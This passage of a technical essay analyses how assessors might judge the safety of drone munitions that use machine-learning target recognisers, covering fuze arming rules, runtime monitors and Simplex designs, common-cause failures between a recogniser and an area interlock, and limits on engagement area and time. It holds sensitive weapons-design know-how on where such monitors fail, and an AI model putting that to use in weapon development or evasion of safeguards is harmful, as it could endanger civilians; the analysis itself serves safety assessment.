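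The second exception needs careful scrutiny. On a small drone, signals such as "airborne" or "at altitude" are likely to come from the flight computer, which may also run the recogniser. A weak launch therefore gives designers a reason to use the kind of signal the guidelines discourage, and such signals give machine learning a way into the arming chain. An assessor who allows them should require that they come from hardware the recogniser cannot write to, and should review that hardware as part of the fuze.

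Reusable drones add another difficulty. A shell fuze needs to arm only once, but the fuze on a drone that returns to base may have to arm, go back to a safe condition and give people on the ground a way to verify that it has done so. The Department of Defense guide lists unsafe returns to base as a concern and advises treating an unmanned system as unsafe until someone or something can verify otherwise.

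Fuze standards are starting to address newer technologies. Ostar-Exel and Picinic list a new American guideline on remotely controlled fuzes, JOTP-057, intended for armed drones that can be recovered safely. It is optional and used where it applies, while MIL-STD-1316 remains mandatory. A NATO counterpart was due for ratification in September 2026. Their report includes AI and machine learning among the technologies affecting fuze standards, but none of the new documents it lists is specifically about them.

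Review boards also have less time. A Pentagon memo of July 2025 called for low-cost, expendable drones in every squad and told weapons boards to respond within 30 days to requests to arm small drones. The boards don't have to approve the requests, but the deadline leaves little time to debate which signals are independent. A programme also cannot skip the review by using a fuze approved for another application. Janow stresses that a certificate covers one fuze configuration in one application, and complains that some contractors and officials have implied otherwise to potential customers.

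Improvised warheads are the weakest case. In March 2026 there were countless drone designs, some of them home-made with 3D printers, and several types of munition for them, according to DefenseScoop's *Armaments consortium to help speed, standardize drone fuze production* (2026). Ben Harris, who runs an industry consortium working on the problem, wanted a common standard that would let soldiers mount munitions on drones safely. He thought modified versions of vetted systems could be ready in about 12 months, but new types of fuze could be more complicated. He also expected manufacturers to object that some safety demands were too hard and would slow production.

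There seems to be no public count of how often improvised drone warheads injure the people who build or carry them, so nobody can say how much more dangerous they are than standard ones. But a mortar bomb's fuze is designed for a violent launch, which a drone never provides, so the original protections no longer match how the weapon is used. Redington's shortcut does not help, because it needs a second factor that someone has shown to be small. If the flight computer on such a drone can also fire the warhead, the assessor has to put the chance of a premature detonation at 1, even while the drone is on the workbench.

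## Using a runtime monitor where the safe limits can be measured

A fuze has little left to do after it confirms a launch, but much of what can go wrong with a munition happens later, while learned software steers it. A runtime monitor can deal with some of these problems by overriding the software near a safety limit. Engineers call this general method runtime assurance, and its best-known success did not involve machine learning.

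In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio to end the dive. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, then took over, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses the incident to introduce run time assurance. The pilot filled the role that a neural network would have in such a system, as a capable controller whose behaviour nobody could guarantee.

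### Simplex, step by step

The basic design is called Simplex. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues about the aviation standard of that name, traces the term to 1998 work by Seto and colleagues. Lui Sha later summed up the idea as using "simplicity to control complexity".

Simplex has an unverified controller, a verified monitor, a verified backup controller and a switch. The unverified controller proposes a command many times a second. Each time, the monitor reads the vehicle's position and speed and calculates whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe if the command went ahead. If it could, the switch lets the command through. Otherwise, it connects the backup, which performs a simple manoeuvre such as a climb or a turn. Control may then return to the unverified controller or stay with the backup until the flight ends.

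The monitor has to look ahead, because a vehicle can obey every rule now and still be certain to break one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it is in what they call the constraint set, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes could stop it in time. In symbols, each rule is a function φ of the vehicle's state *x*, and the rule holds when φ(*x*) ≥ 0. A set *S* of states is safe if every state in it obeys all the rules and the controls can keep the vehicle inside it:

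*x*(t₀) ∈ *S* implies *x*(t) ∈ *S* for all t ≥ t₀.

The size of *S* depends on the backup, since a car with better brakes can safely drive closer to the wall.

The same reasoning applies to the example munition, which has to stay inside its assigned area. Suppose it flies straight at the boundary at 40 metres per second, and its backup is a turn banked at 45 degrees. The radius of that turn is *v*²/*g*, or about 163 metres. If the monitor and controls take a second to respond, the munition travels another 40 metres before turning, and a tailwind of 10 metres per second adds about 75 more. The monitor therefore has to act roughly 280 metres before the boundary.

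The calculation doesn't depend on the neural network, so developers can retrain the network without repeating the monitor's proof. This is useful for a weapon whose recogniser may need retraining for each country it flies over. But the NASA memorandum *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) rejects the idea that a monitor excuses developers from checking the complex software. It calls for evidence that the whole system is safe and counts a well-made controller as another layer of protection.

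### Altering a command instead of replacing it

A safety filter is less abrupt than switching to a backup. It passes safe commands through and changes unsafe ones as little as possible. Among the commands *u* that keep the vehicle in the safe set, it picks the one that minimises ‖*u* − *u*_desired‖, the distance from the controller's original command. If the munition's software commands a turn that would pass too close to the boundary, the filter might tighten the turn.

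Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, worked out how a neural-network flight controller with such a filter might satisfy American military airworthiness criteria. In the two sections of the criteria they studied, they found two requirements that a complex network could not practically meet through ordinary verification, one on eliminating software hazards and the other on verifying all the functions of the integrated system. They propose an argument by induction instead. If the vehicle satisfies its safety constraints now, the filter can find a command that will satisfy them at the next step, and so on for the rest of the flight.

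This works only if a single command can satisfy all the constraints that engineers choose. As Rowanhill and colleagues acknowledge, the argument also covers only the hazards that the constraints rule out. A filter that enforces a boundary on the map therefore does not prevent a strike on the wrong target inside it.

A filter suits a circling munition but could be dangerous during a dive, when a small change in steering may cause a large change in harm. For example, the filter might nudge the munition away from the boundary and into the house beside the truck. There is also no command halfway between firing and not firing. Once an attack has begun, a plain switch to an abort is probably the better design.

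### What the aviation standard asks for

The main civil standard is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to proving complex software sound before flight.

The standard requires evidence that the monitor, the switch and the backup (which it calls a recovery function) are trustworthy. It adds an input manager, which checks incoming data for consistency before the other parts rely on it. Designers set the bounds in advance and choose a trigger threshold, such as the 280 metres above. If the aircraft still breaks a bound, ASTM counts this as a failure of the runtime assurance system, so designers cannot blame an unpredictable neural network.

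According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor and the components that work with it need the same level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. Under their coverage test, every point where the complex function may operate must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, designers must supply it or prohibit operation there.

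The example munition fails this test near the end of its dive. Suppose it dives at 45 degrees and 60 metres per second, and needs 100 metres of height to respond to an abort and pull out. For a little over two seconds before impact, it is too low to pull out. The standard's remedy is to keep the munition out of that region, but every attack has to pass through it. The only recovery left is to stop the warhead from detonating, if the fuze allows that so late.

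Nagarajan and colleagues list operational limits that a monitor could enforce, including duration, altitude, speed and area. Neither their list nor the bounds in the Department of Defense guide include the target's identity.

### How well monitors have worked in flight

Auto GCAS is the strongest evidence that runtime assurance works. It uses GPS to compare the aircraft's projected path with a digital terrain map and begins its recovery at the last instant, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. The military added it to the F-35 in 2019.

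The counts of lives saved differ slightly. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 saves and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Both pages are undated, so one may be older. Either count is persuasive, because a jet diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths and 26% of aircraft losses (Weber 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of such fatalities, but that is a claim about its potential, not a count of crashes avoided.

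The system also must not intervene when pilots fly low on purpose. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, states that the system "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions". The 2017 edition of F3269 similarly advised manufacturers to minimise nuisance triggers, because false alarms undermine users' confidence and reduce efficiency. In a munition, each nuisance trigger could abort an attack, and soldiers would have a strong reason to ask for a way to turn the monitor off.

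Monitors for learned or otherwise autonomous pilots have a much shorter record. The defence company Shield AI has been developing one for Hivemind, its AI software for flying missions. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025), a post on the company's blog, describes three tests from that year. In June, the monitor flew on a Cessna and issued "Pull Up" alerts when it detected a simulated terrain conflict. In August, Hivemind steered a remote-control aircraft towards simulated terrain, and the monitor intervened. By November, the monitor was handling terrain and other air traffic together, including a case with terrain on one side of an aircraft and traffic on the other.

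These demonstrations are encouraging, but they come from the monitor's maker, and the post gives no failure rate. To detect other aircraft, the November test relied on a receiver that picks up the positions they broadcast. Aircraft that do not broadcast their positions were left for the next phase. Logan describes the monitor's job as ensuring that Hivemind's commands "do not pose a flight safety risk", so a drone could pass the monitor's checks while flying towards the wrong truck.

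### Testing the conditions on weapon release

Auto GCAS benefits from four conditions. Engineers can express the safe limit as a height, the aircraft can compare its position with a map without the pilot's help, there is usually time to pull up, and climbing is safe. An assessor can check whether each condition has an equivalent when a weapon is about to fire.

Some limits on firing are easy to express in measurable quantities. A monitor can forbid arming outside a given square or after a given time, and the function φ is then a distance or a number of minutes. The nearest thing to a measurement of whether the truck is military is the recogniser's own score, and a monitor that used it would be checking the recogniser against itself. Whether an attack is lawful is even harder to measure, because it can depend on what the truck is being used for and who is nearby.

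The monitor must also sense the quantities it checks. Brat and Pai recommend that the monitored variables be observable, and that conditions which make the complex software fail should not also disable the monitor. A satellite receiver can supply the munition's position without any machine learning. However, jamming might defeat both the navigation and the area limit, so the assessor has to count shared sensors as a common cause of failure. The evidence for the truck's identity comes from the camera, and only the recogniser can interpret it.

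Time is less of a problem for weapon release than for an aircraft about to crash if the monitor checks before release, because it only has to withhold a signal rather than fly a manoeuvre. Intervening after release is much harder. An unguided bomb has no backup controller to switch to, and the example munition can pull out only until it reaches 100 metres.

Whether a safe fallback exists depends on the weapon. An aircraft can usually keep its bomb and fly home. The loitering munition can go back to circling, but only until it runs out of power. Brat and Pai want engineers to verify that the fallback is safe from any state in which the monitor might invoke it. An air-defence battery facing an incoming missile may have no such fallback.

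The assessor can therefore accept a runtime monitor as an interlock on place and time, if its sensors are reliable and it triggers early enough to abort before a limit is crossed. The monitor cannot serve as an interlock on which truck the weapon selects, even with ample time and a safe abort, because there is no measurable limit for it to check.

### When the monitor itself has to be learned

A vendor may offer a more limited monitor that checks only whether an image is similar enough to the training data for the recogniser to classify it reliably. If the image is too different, the monitor blocks the nomination.

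Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, explain why it is difficult to monitor whether an image recogniser is operating in conditions where it works. Many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned, so the assessor would have a second neural network to assess. A fixed program would need a complete definition of those conditions, which is hard to write for anything that interprets images. The network also gets some familiar-looking images wrong, and nobody can list these in advance. They add that a related design, which allows more uncertainty when the situation is less risky, has a circularity problem, because establishing what the situation is may itself require trustworthy perception.

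Civil aviation practice grades assurance from A, the strictest, to E. If the protective wrapper around a network needs level A, the network still has to reach at least level C. The monitor must correctly detect all the network's failures in all operating conditions, and none of those failures may cause the monitor to fail. Fenn and colleagues think engineers could in principle isolate the monitor from the network's failures, but are unsure whether a learned function can meet the other requirements.

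Ordinary instruments can partly help. Fenn and colleagues describe a separate sensor that checks for conditions known to degrade a network, such as poor light. A light meter and a fixed rule could stop the recogniser from nominating anything after dusk. A position check could restrict it to regions where somebody has tested it, which might have caught Maven's move from Afghanistan to Ukraine. Neither check would detect an ordinary civilian truck that the recogniser misidentifies in good light and in a tested region.

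More capable models have not removed this difficulty. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still propose Simplex as the runtime layer for machines that use large, general-purpose models. Their design converts what the model perceives into an explicit description that conventional software can check. They concede that errors and uncertainty in perception carry over into that description, so the software could apply its rules correctly and still reach the wrong result because the model had mislabelled a truck.

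### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

Safety standards normally prohibit a monitor from relying on machine-learning outputs that can't be verified. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a limited exception for driverless cars.

The starting point is an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which uses a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm to look for obstacles that the car's neural network has missed. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the equipment. This gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. However, the design is cautious and may brake hard for an object in the next lane.

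Synergistic Simplex lets the monitor use the network's lane detection to decide whether an obstacle is in the way. Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a graph, with arrows showing which functions depend on which. The monitor may use a learned output only if no path of arrows connects it to the monitored function, in either direction. They exclude anything upstream of the obstacle detector because a fault there could corrupt both the detector and the monitor. They also exclude anything downstream because using it would create a loop that their proof does not cover.

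They prove that, under these conditions, a fault in the learned obstacle detector cannot cause a system failure if lane detection is correct. The proof does not cover the case where both are faulty, in which Synergistic Simplex is less safe than Perception Simplex but no less safe than having no monitor. If every fault has a 50% chance of spreading along each arrow, their formulas give a failure probability of 50% for Perception Simplex, 62.5% for Synergistic Simplex and 75% with no monitor.

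The driving simulations were small, with ten runs for each combination of design and scenario. When the network missed an obstacle in the car's own lane, the unmonitored car crashed every time and both monitored versions always stopped. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, no version crashed, but Perception Simplex completed only 10% of the routes. Synergistic Simplex completed 70% because a little machine learning made its monitor less obstructive.

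The guarantee is limited because two functions can count as independent even if they use the same camera. The rule forbids a path from one function to the other but allows a shared source. In the main experiment, lane and obstacle detection both came from one end-to-end network, so a single fault could affect both and put the car in the case that the proof doesn't cover. Bansal and colleagues also assume that sensors work and obstacles stay still, although they say the guarantee also applies to obstacles moving away.

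The example munition needs a different guarantee. The verified part of the driving system establishes that an obstacle exists without classifying it, but the munition must establish whether the truck is civilian. A car can also treat every doubtful object as an obstacle, because the usual result is an unnecessary stop. A munition that treated every doubtful truck as civilian would be much safer for civilians, but it might seldom attack anything.

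Lane detection makes the car's monitor less cautious by identifying obstacles for it to discount. If a learned component could cancel an abort in the same way, its mistakes could let an attack proceed that the monitor would have stopped. An assessor can more readily accept learned software that can add an abort but never cancel one. Its mistakes would then prevent some attacks, and might leave troops without support, but they would not loosen the limits on area and time.

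## Calculating whether the interlock fails independently

An area limit protects people outside the area only if it works on the occasions when the recogniser is wrong. Suppose a village lies just outside the example munition's assigned area. The recogniser wrongly nominates 2% of the civilian trucks it views there, and in bench tests the area limit fails to block an attack once in 10,000 demands. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the operator approves every nomination. For any one truck,

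P(attack) = P(wrong nomination) × P(limit fails, given a wrong nomination).

This formula always holds, but an assessor can use the bench figure for its last term only if the two failures are independent, meaning that a wrong nomination doesn't make the limit more likely to fail. The answer is then 0.02 × 0.0001, or two in a million.

Now suppose that 1% of wrong nominations come from a cause that also defeats the area limit. For example, the crew might load yesterday's mission file, which contains both the recogniser's settings for the terrain and the boundary of the area. The settings are wrong for today's terrain, and yesterday's boundary included the village. In these cases the limit is certain to fail, and in the other 99% the bench figure still applies:

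0.02 × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0002.

That is two in 10,000, about a hundred times worse. Making the area limit a hundred times more reliable in bench tests would reduce the risk only from 2.02 to 2.00 in 10,000.

The 1% is an assumption and would be hard to measure. By the rule for clean trials, testers would need about 300 wrong nominations in which the limit always worked to show that the share is below 1%, so they would have to show the recogniser some 15,000 civilian trucks. They would need about 1.5 million trucks to show that the share is below one in 10,000, the level at which the shared cause would add no more risk than the independent failures. A test crew that loads the right file every morning would never encounter this cause, so the assessor has to look for it in the design.

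Fuze engineers use the same multiplication when they combine two safety features. Fowler (1999), in the Navy report *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles*, allows it only if the features are truly independent, and concedes that total independence is impossible. Two mechanical locks, for instance, may depend on the same housing. Fowler also reports that the Navy had put more than 175,000 of one family of safety devices into service without a safety failure. If each device counts as one trial without a failure, this record supports a failure rate no higher than about 17 in a million. That bound is well above the limit of one in a million, so showing that the devices meet the limit also requires an argument that their safety features are independent.

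### Why building things separately is not enough

To seek independence, separate teams can write several versions of a program from one specification. With three versions, two correct ones can outvote a faulty one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), engineers proposed this in 1978 but found it expensive, and interest has revived now that language models write programs cheaply.

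Careful experiments have shown that separately developed software versions cannot be assumed to fail independently (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012, *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*). Some inputs are hard for every developer to handle correctly. Using separate versions can still improve reliability considerably on average, but the improvement for a particular system cannot be calculated by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities.

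A vendor might offer a second recogniser, trained by another company, to check the first. Suppose each is wrong about 2% of civilian trucks, but all the errors fall on the dustiest 10% of trucks, where each recogniser errs 20% of the time. Even if their errors on any given dusty truck are independent, both are wrong about 10% × 20% × 20% of all trucks, or 0.4%. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.04%, which is ten times too low. In general,

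P(both fail) = *p*A × *p*B + Cov(θA, θB),

where θ is a recogniser's chance of failing on a particular input, and the covariance measures how far the two find the same inputs hard. An assessor is unlikely to know the covariance for two neural networks. The same problem affects AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the design of monitors that fail independently as a key challenge.

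### Drawing a shared cause in a fault tree

Fuze engineers do these calculations with fault trees. Redington describes building one from a logic diagram of the system, joining component failures through gates. At an AND gate every input must fail, so the probabilities multiply. At an OR gate one failure is enough, and for independent inputs the probability is A + B − AB. Some analysts add A and B, which is close enough when both are small. But if three people each toss a coin, adding gives a 150% chance of at least one head. The error matters in fuzes because analysts by convention enter a probability of 100% for software. Redington takes any total above 100% as a sign that the analyst doesn't understand the system, and thinks a tree that depends on probabilities below one in a trillion misses the point.

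A shared cause is easy to lose at an AND gate. Let A be the recogniser's own errors, B the area limit's own failures, and S the old mission file. An attack in the village requires (A or S) and (B or S), which simplifies to

S or (A and B).

An error in the mission file is therefore enough by itself to cause the failure, and its probability of two in 10,000 makes up nearly all the risk. If the analyst draws the error as two unrelated events, one on each side of the gate, the tree gives 0.02 × 0.0003, or six in a million, which is about 34 times too low. This mistake is easy to make because one engineer may have labelled the event "wrong terrain settings" and another "wrong boundary". An assessor should ask what could cause each event at the bottom of the tree.

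The fuze standard, as reprinted by Integrated Publishing, requires that the safety system not be susceptible to common-mode failures (failures with a common cause) and that it have no single point of failure before arming starts. Redington says the fault tree's primary purpose is to prove that no such single points exist, so the tree's structure deserves more attention than the final number.

A fault tree can include only the causes that somebody thought of. Redington's list of surprises from a 40-year career includes certified components that failed because of the "pass" mark put on them. An inspection that damages every part it approves could defeat any amount of redundancy. Fuze fault trees also have no single standard, although Ostar-Exel and Picinic list a new procedure as in process.

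### Finding what the protections share

The assessor can start by listing everything the recogniser and the interlock each need to work, and then look for items on both lists.

| Shared item | How it could defeat both | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A false position selects the wrong terrain settings and puts the munition inside its boundary | Trace every input to the device that measured it |
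| Clock | A stopped clock passes off old images as current and keeps the time limit from expiring | Trace the timing signals and check them against an event at a known time |
| Power | A voltage dip corrupts the image and resets the limit to "permit" | Trace supply and ground wiring; lower the voltage on the bench |
| Map data | One outdated file supplies both the terrain settings and the boundary | Ask who made each file, when, and from what source |
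| Processor | A fault in the recogniser overwrites the limit's memory | Look for shared chips, memory and data lines |
| Software supplier | Both programs contain the same faulty library, or both teams misread the same requirement | Compare libraries, development tools and the origin of each requirement |
| Adversary | An enemy sets out a decoy and transmits false satellite signals | Have a test team attack both, and record how much harder that is than attacking one |

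Signals on separate wires are not necessarily independent. In Fowler's example, a missile sends "intent to launch" and "first maneuver" signals to its safety device on different lines, but both signals are steady voltages. One stray 28-volt signal that reaches both lines can satisfy both conditions.

The tracing has to continue through the software. Conventional safety monitors often assume that the output of perception software is correct, according to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024). If an area limit checks the truck's position instead of the munition's, that position probably comes from the learned tracker, so the supposedly separate limit would depend on machine learning.

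A flawed requirement shared by two systems is harder to spot than shared wiring. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel while other tanks still held plenty. Littlewood and Rushby recount that two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one judged healthier could not transmit its commands. A separate device monitored for low fuel, but the warning computer suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The pumping and the warning both failed because they relied on the same mistaken definition of a healthy fuel computer. The designers had probably wanted to avoid false alarms, and an assessor should expect similar pressure to let a munition's recogniser overrule its area limit.

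Good test results do not rule out such mistakes. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, warns in its guidance that design defects can survive rigorous verification and testing until an unusual event triggers them in redundant equipment. Checklists help only partly. The machinery standard ISO 13849-1, as reprinted in Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines*, awards 15 points for physically separating signal paths and 20 for using different technologies. The example munition could earn points for both and still load everything from one outdated mission file.

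An enemy is a different kind of common cause because it chooses when the failures happen. The figures of 2% and one in 10,000 apply to ordinary conditions. If an enemy can produce a wrong nomination and defeat the limit at the same moment, both probabilities are close to 1, even if the two never fail together by accident. Jamming can affect several protections with even less effort. The assessor should treat any combined attack that an enemy could easily carry out as certain to happen.

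### The fuze rules on logic devices

Fuzes increasingly use electronic logic, which creates more opportunities for shared faults. The Department of Defense's *Technical Manual for the Use of Logic Devices in Safety Features* (JOTP-051, 2012) addresses this problem. Its requirements match those in a March 2011 manual, which Hughes summarised for the fuze industry in *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices* (2011).

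Designers must use the least complex device that can practically do each job. If every safety feature relies on logic devices, at least two features must use dissimilar ones, such as a microcontroller and a custom chip. Where practical, one feature should consist of discrete components. The features' logic must be physically and functionally separate, and its power should come from a separate supply that switches on as late as possible. Timing functions need independent clocks based on different technologies, or a check against an event at a known time. The rule for the arming delay is slightly looser and lets a shared fault remain only near the end of the delay.

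Some of the other rules would exclude a neural network from a safety feature. Designers must disclose and assess every function in the device, and the device must not be reprogrammable. *Technical Manual for the use of Logic Devices* (Hughes, 2007) contains an earlier version of the rules, which allowed no erasable memory. The 2011 rules permit memory that stores its contents as electric charge, provided that a separate, dedicated device confirms the contents before use.

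Hughes's 2007 definition of a safety feature covers everything from the sensor to the lock. By that definition, two dissimilar chips that read the same accelerometer are not fully separate features.

The 2012 rules in JOTP-051 are for fuzes, but an assessor can reasonably apply them to an area limit too. They work best against faults in chips and wiring, but two dissimilar chips given the same wrong boundary will both permit the attack. The rules were still current in 2026, when a revision was in process.

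### Backing a complex channel with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two numbers without assuming that failures are independent. Their work grew out of Littlewood's involvement with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it is free of faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could plausibly claim that its design will never fail.

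Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby call B "perfect" if it will never suffer one of the critical failures that the safety case defines, however long it operates. The claim may be wrong, so the assessor gives a probability that B is imperfect. They then show that

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

A perfect B never fails, so both channels can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect. The proof assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, the same for every demand. A's failure on a given demand therefore does not change the probability that B is imperfect, and the assessor may multiply that probability by the probability that A fails.

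In the munition, the recogniser is A and the area limit is B, since an attack in the village happens only if both fail to prevent it. The result holds even if a dusty truck that confuses the recogniser also exposes a flaw in the limit, because its proof starts from the assumption that any flaw in B shows up whenever A fails.

The resulting bound is weaker. If the assessor puts the chance that the area limit is imperfect at 1%, the bound is 2% × 1%, or two in 10,000. Getting back to two in a million would require a 1 in 10,000 chance of imperfection, the most optimistic value that Littlewood and Rushby consider credible. The bound is also not a steady accident rate, because every munition of the same design either has the same flaw or lacks it. There is a 99% chance that the limit never fails in this way and a 1% chance that it may fail across the whole fleet.

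### What could support a claim of perfection

The strongest evidence that an interlock has no faults is a precise specification, a computer-checked proof that the program meets it, and tests that reveal no failures. An area limit is a good candidate for this claim because it compares a few numbers with a fixed boundary. The proof should cover the code that actually runs, and the analysis should extend to the sensor and to the switch that blocks arming. One failure in a final test disproves the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel. Nobody could make this claim for the recogniser, because it has already failed on 2% of civilian trucks.

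The probability of imperfection is still a judgement. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody had experience of assessing it, so they had little idea what values assessors would choose. Even so, stating a probability is more candid than assuming perfection. Bansal and colleagues, in their proof for driverless cars, assume that the safety layer never produces a fault within its verified domain.

### How doubts about the channels become linked

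The theorem assumes that both probabilities are known, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and one discovery can change both beliefs. If the recogniser does badly in tests, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust their area limit less too.

Suppose the developers are equally likely to be careful or careless. If they are careful, the recogniser errs 1% of the time and the limit has a 0.2% chance of being imperfect. If they are careless, the figures are 3% and 1.8%. The averages are still 2% and 1%, but multiplying the figures within each case and then averaging the products gives 2.8 in 10,000, whereas multiplying the averages gives 2 in 10,000. The link between the two doubts therefore raises the risk by 40%, far less than the mission file did.

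Littlewood and Rushby handle both problems by adding a probability C that something common to the channels makes them both fail:

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

They suggest one in 100,000 for C in a well-designed system whose channels share almost nothing. If the complex channel fails once in a thousand demands and there is a 1% chance that the simple one is imperfect, the total is about two in 100,000. Improving both channels cannot bring the total below C. British nuclear assessors likewise have a recommended limit of one in 100,000 on how low a figure anyone may claim for common-cause faults.

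Such a low value would be hard to justify for a small munition, because its recogniser and area limit share a battery, an airframe and probably a mission file. If C is one in a thousand, the risk to a truck in the village is about 1.2 in a thousand, and C accounts for five-sixths of it. Separating the mission files would then reduce the risk more than another proof about the area limit would.

Littlewood and Povyakalo propose another method, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that the recogniser errs less than 2% of the time, and 90% confident that the limit has less than a 1% chance of being imperfect, can be 85% confident that the bound is below two in 10,000. This works even if the doubts are linked, but it leaves a 15% chance that the true figure is higher.

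### What a perfect interlock can miss

A perfect interlock does what its safety specification requires, but the specification may not describe the harm. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. The aircraft had rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. The designers of a monitor had considered such rates physically implausible, so the monitor treated them as a data link failure, and the resulting automatic reset blanked the displays. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor had not failed, because it did exactly what its designers had specified.

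One recommendation is for designers to monitor properties taken from the safety case for the whole system, because mistakes often lie in the detailed requirements for a component. Even a well-chosen property may match the real danger in some cases and not in others. The match is therefore a matter of reliability, and nobody can prove it perfect once and for all.

The area limit's specification covers only attacks outside the boundary. If a civilian truck drives from the village into the area, and the operator approves every nomination, the risk to that truck is the recogniser's full 2%, even with a perfect limit.

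## Setting limits of area, time and target type

Commanders can set engagement limits before launch, restricting where, when and against what type of object a weapon may act. Giving a munition less ground to search, or less time to search it, can reduce the risk that it strikes the wrong object. A simple program can enforce a limit on area or time, but a limit on target type is usually much weaker because the machine-learning recogniser itself has to apply it.

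### How much a smaller area helps

Suppose the example munition may search ten square kilometres, each containing three civilian trucks, and views every truck once. At an error rate of 2%, it will wrongly nominate 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 trucks on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong nomination is about 45%. Cutting the area to one square kilometre leaves three trucks, so the average falls to 0.06 and the chance to about 6%.

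The recogniser still errs on 2% of the civilian trucks it views, but it views a tenth as many. A smaller area can also make the recogniser look more accurate without improving it. Suppose the ten square kilometres also contain two military trucks, and the recogniser nominates 90% of the military trucks it sees. Over the whole area it makes 1.8 correct nominations and 0.6 wrong ones on average, so a quarter are wrong. If the commander knows which square kilometre holds both military trucks and limits the weapon to it, the share falls to about 3%. That improvement comes from the commander's information, and if the military trucks have since left the square, every nomination there will be wrong.

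The calculation also assumes that the munition views each truck once. If it searches the smaller area for just as long as the large one, it may view each truck ten times. If its errors were independent, it would then wrongly nominate an average of 0.55 trucks at least once, nearly as many as in the large area. Errors on the same truck are usually correlated, so the real figure is between 0.06 and 0.55. Shrinking the area without shortening the search may therefore reduce wrong nominations by less than the calculation suggests.

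Traffic is another reason to limit time. If a road brings 20 civilian trucks an hour into the single square kilometre, ten more will arrive during a half-hour search. With one view per truck, the expected number of wrong nominations is

*e* × (*DA* + *rT*),

where *e* is the error rate, *D* the number of civilian trucks per square kilometre at the start, *A* the area, *r* the arrival rate and *T* the search time. For half an hour this gives 0.02 × (3 + 10) = 0.26, more than four times the original estimate. For five minutes it gives about 0.09.

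The commander has to estimate *D* and *r* before launch. If people then flee a nearby village and a hundred trucks drive through the square, the munition will wrongly nominate an average of two of them as targets, even though it stays within its area.

### What the limits have to measure

An area limit depends on the munition's measurement of its own position, so a false or missing satellite position can defeat it. The limit should apply to the projected point of impact rather than just the munition's current position. A munition that starts a 45-degree dive from 300 metres up will land about 300 metres ahead, so it could start the dive inside the boundary and hit a truck outside. A fixed formula can calculate the point of impact from position, height and velocity without using the camera, but it has to keep recalculating because the learned tracker is steering. The boundary must also be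 far enough from any nearby village that fragments will not reach the village.

Safety margins take up a larger share of a small area than of a large one. In the earlier example, a munition flying straight at the boundary with a tailwind had to start turning about 280 metres before reaching it. In a square of one square kilometre, this leaves only 0.19 square kilometres where the munition can fly in any direction without triggering the monitor. A square of ten square kilometres keeps about two-thirds of its area. Designers can avoid some of the loss by allowing the munition to fly over a larger area than it may attack, as long as the arming interlock checks the smaller area.

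A time limit needs only a clock, but designers must decide when the clock starts and what has to happen before it runs out. If the limit applies to the start of the weapon's dive, the impact can come after the deadline. If the clock starts at launch, the limit doesn't account for how old the commander's information already was. An assessor should ask for a limit on the time between the last check of the area and impact.

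### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A munition that has lost its radio link cannot obtain that input, so it must terminate the engagement.

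The area requirement is fairly new. The 2012 Department of Defense directive mentioned only a timeframe. Scharre (2023), of the Washington think tank CNAS, notes this addition and says the 2012 wording was stricter in another respect, because it required the measures to "ensure" the result.

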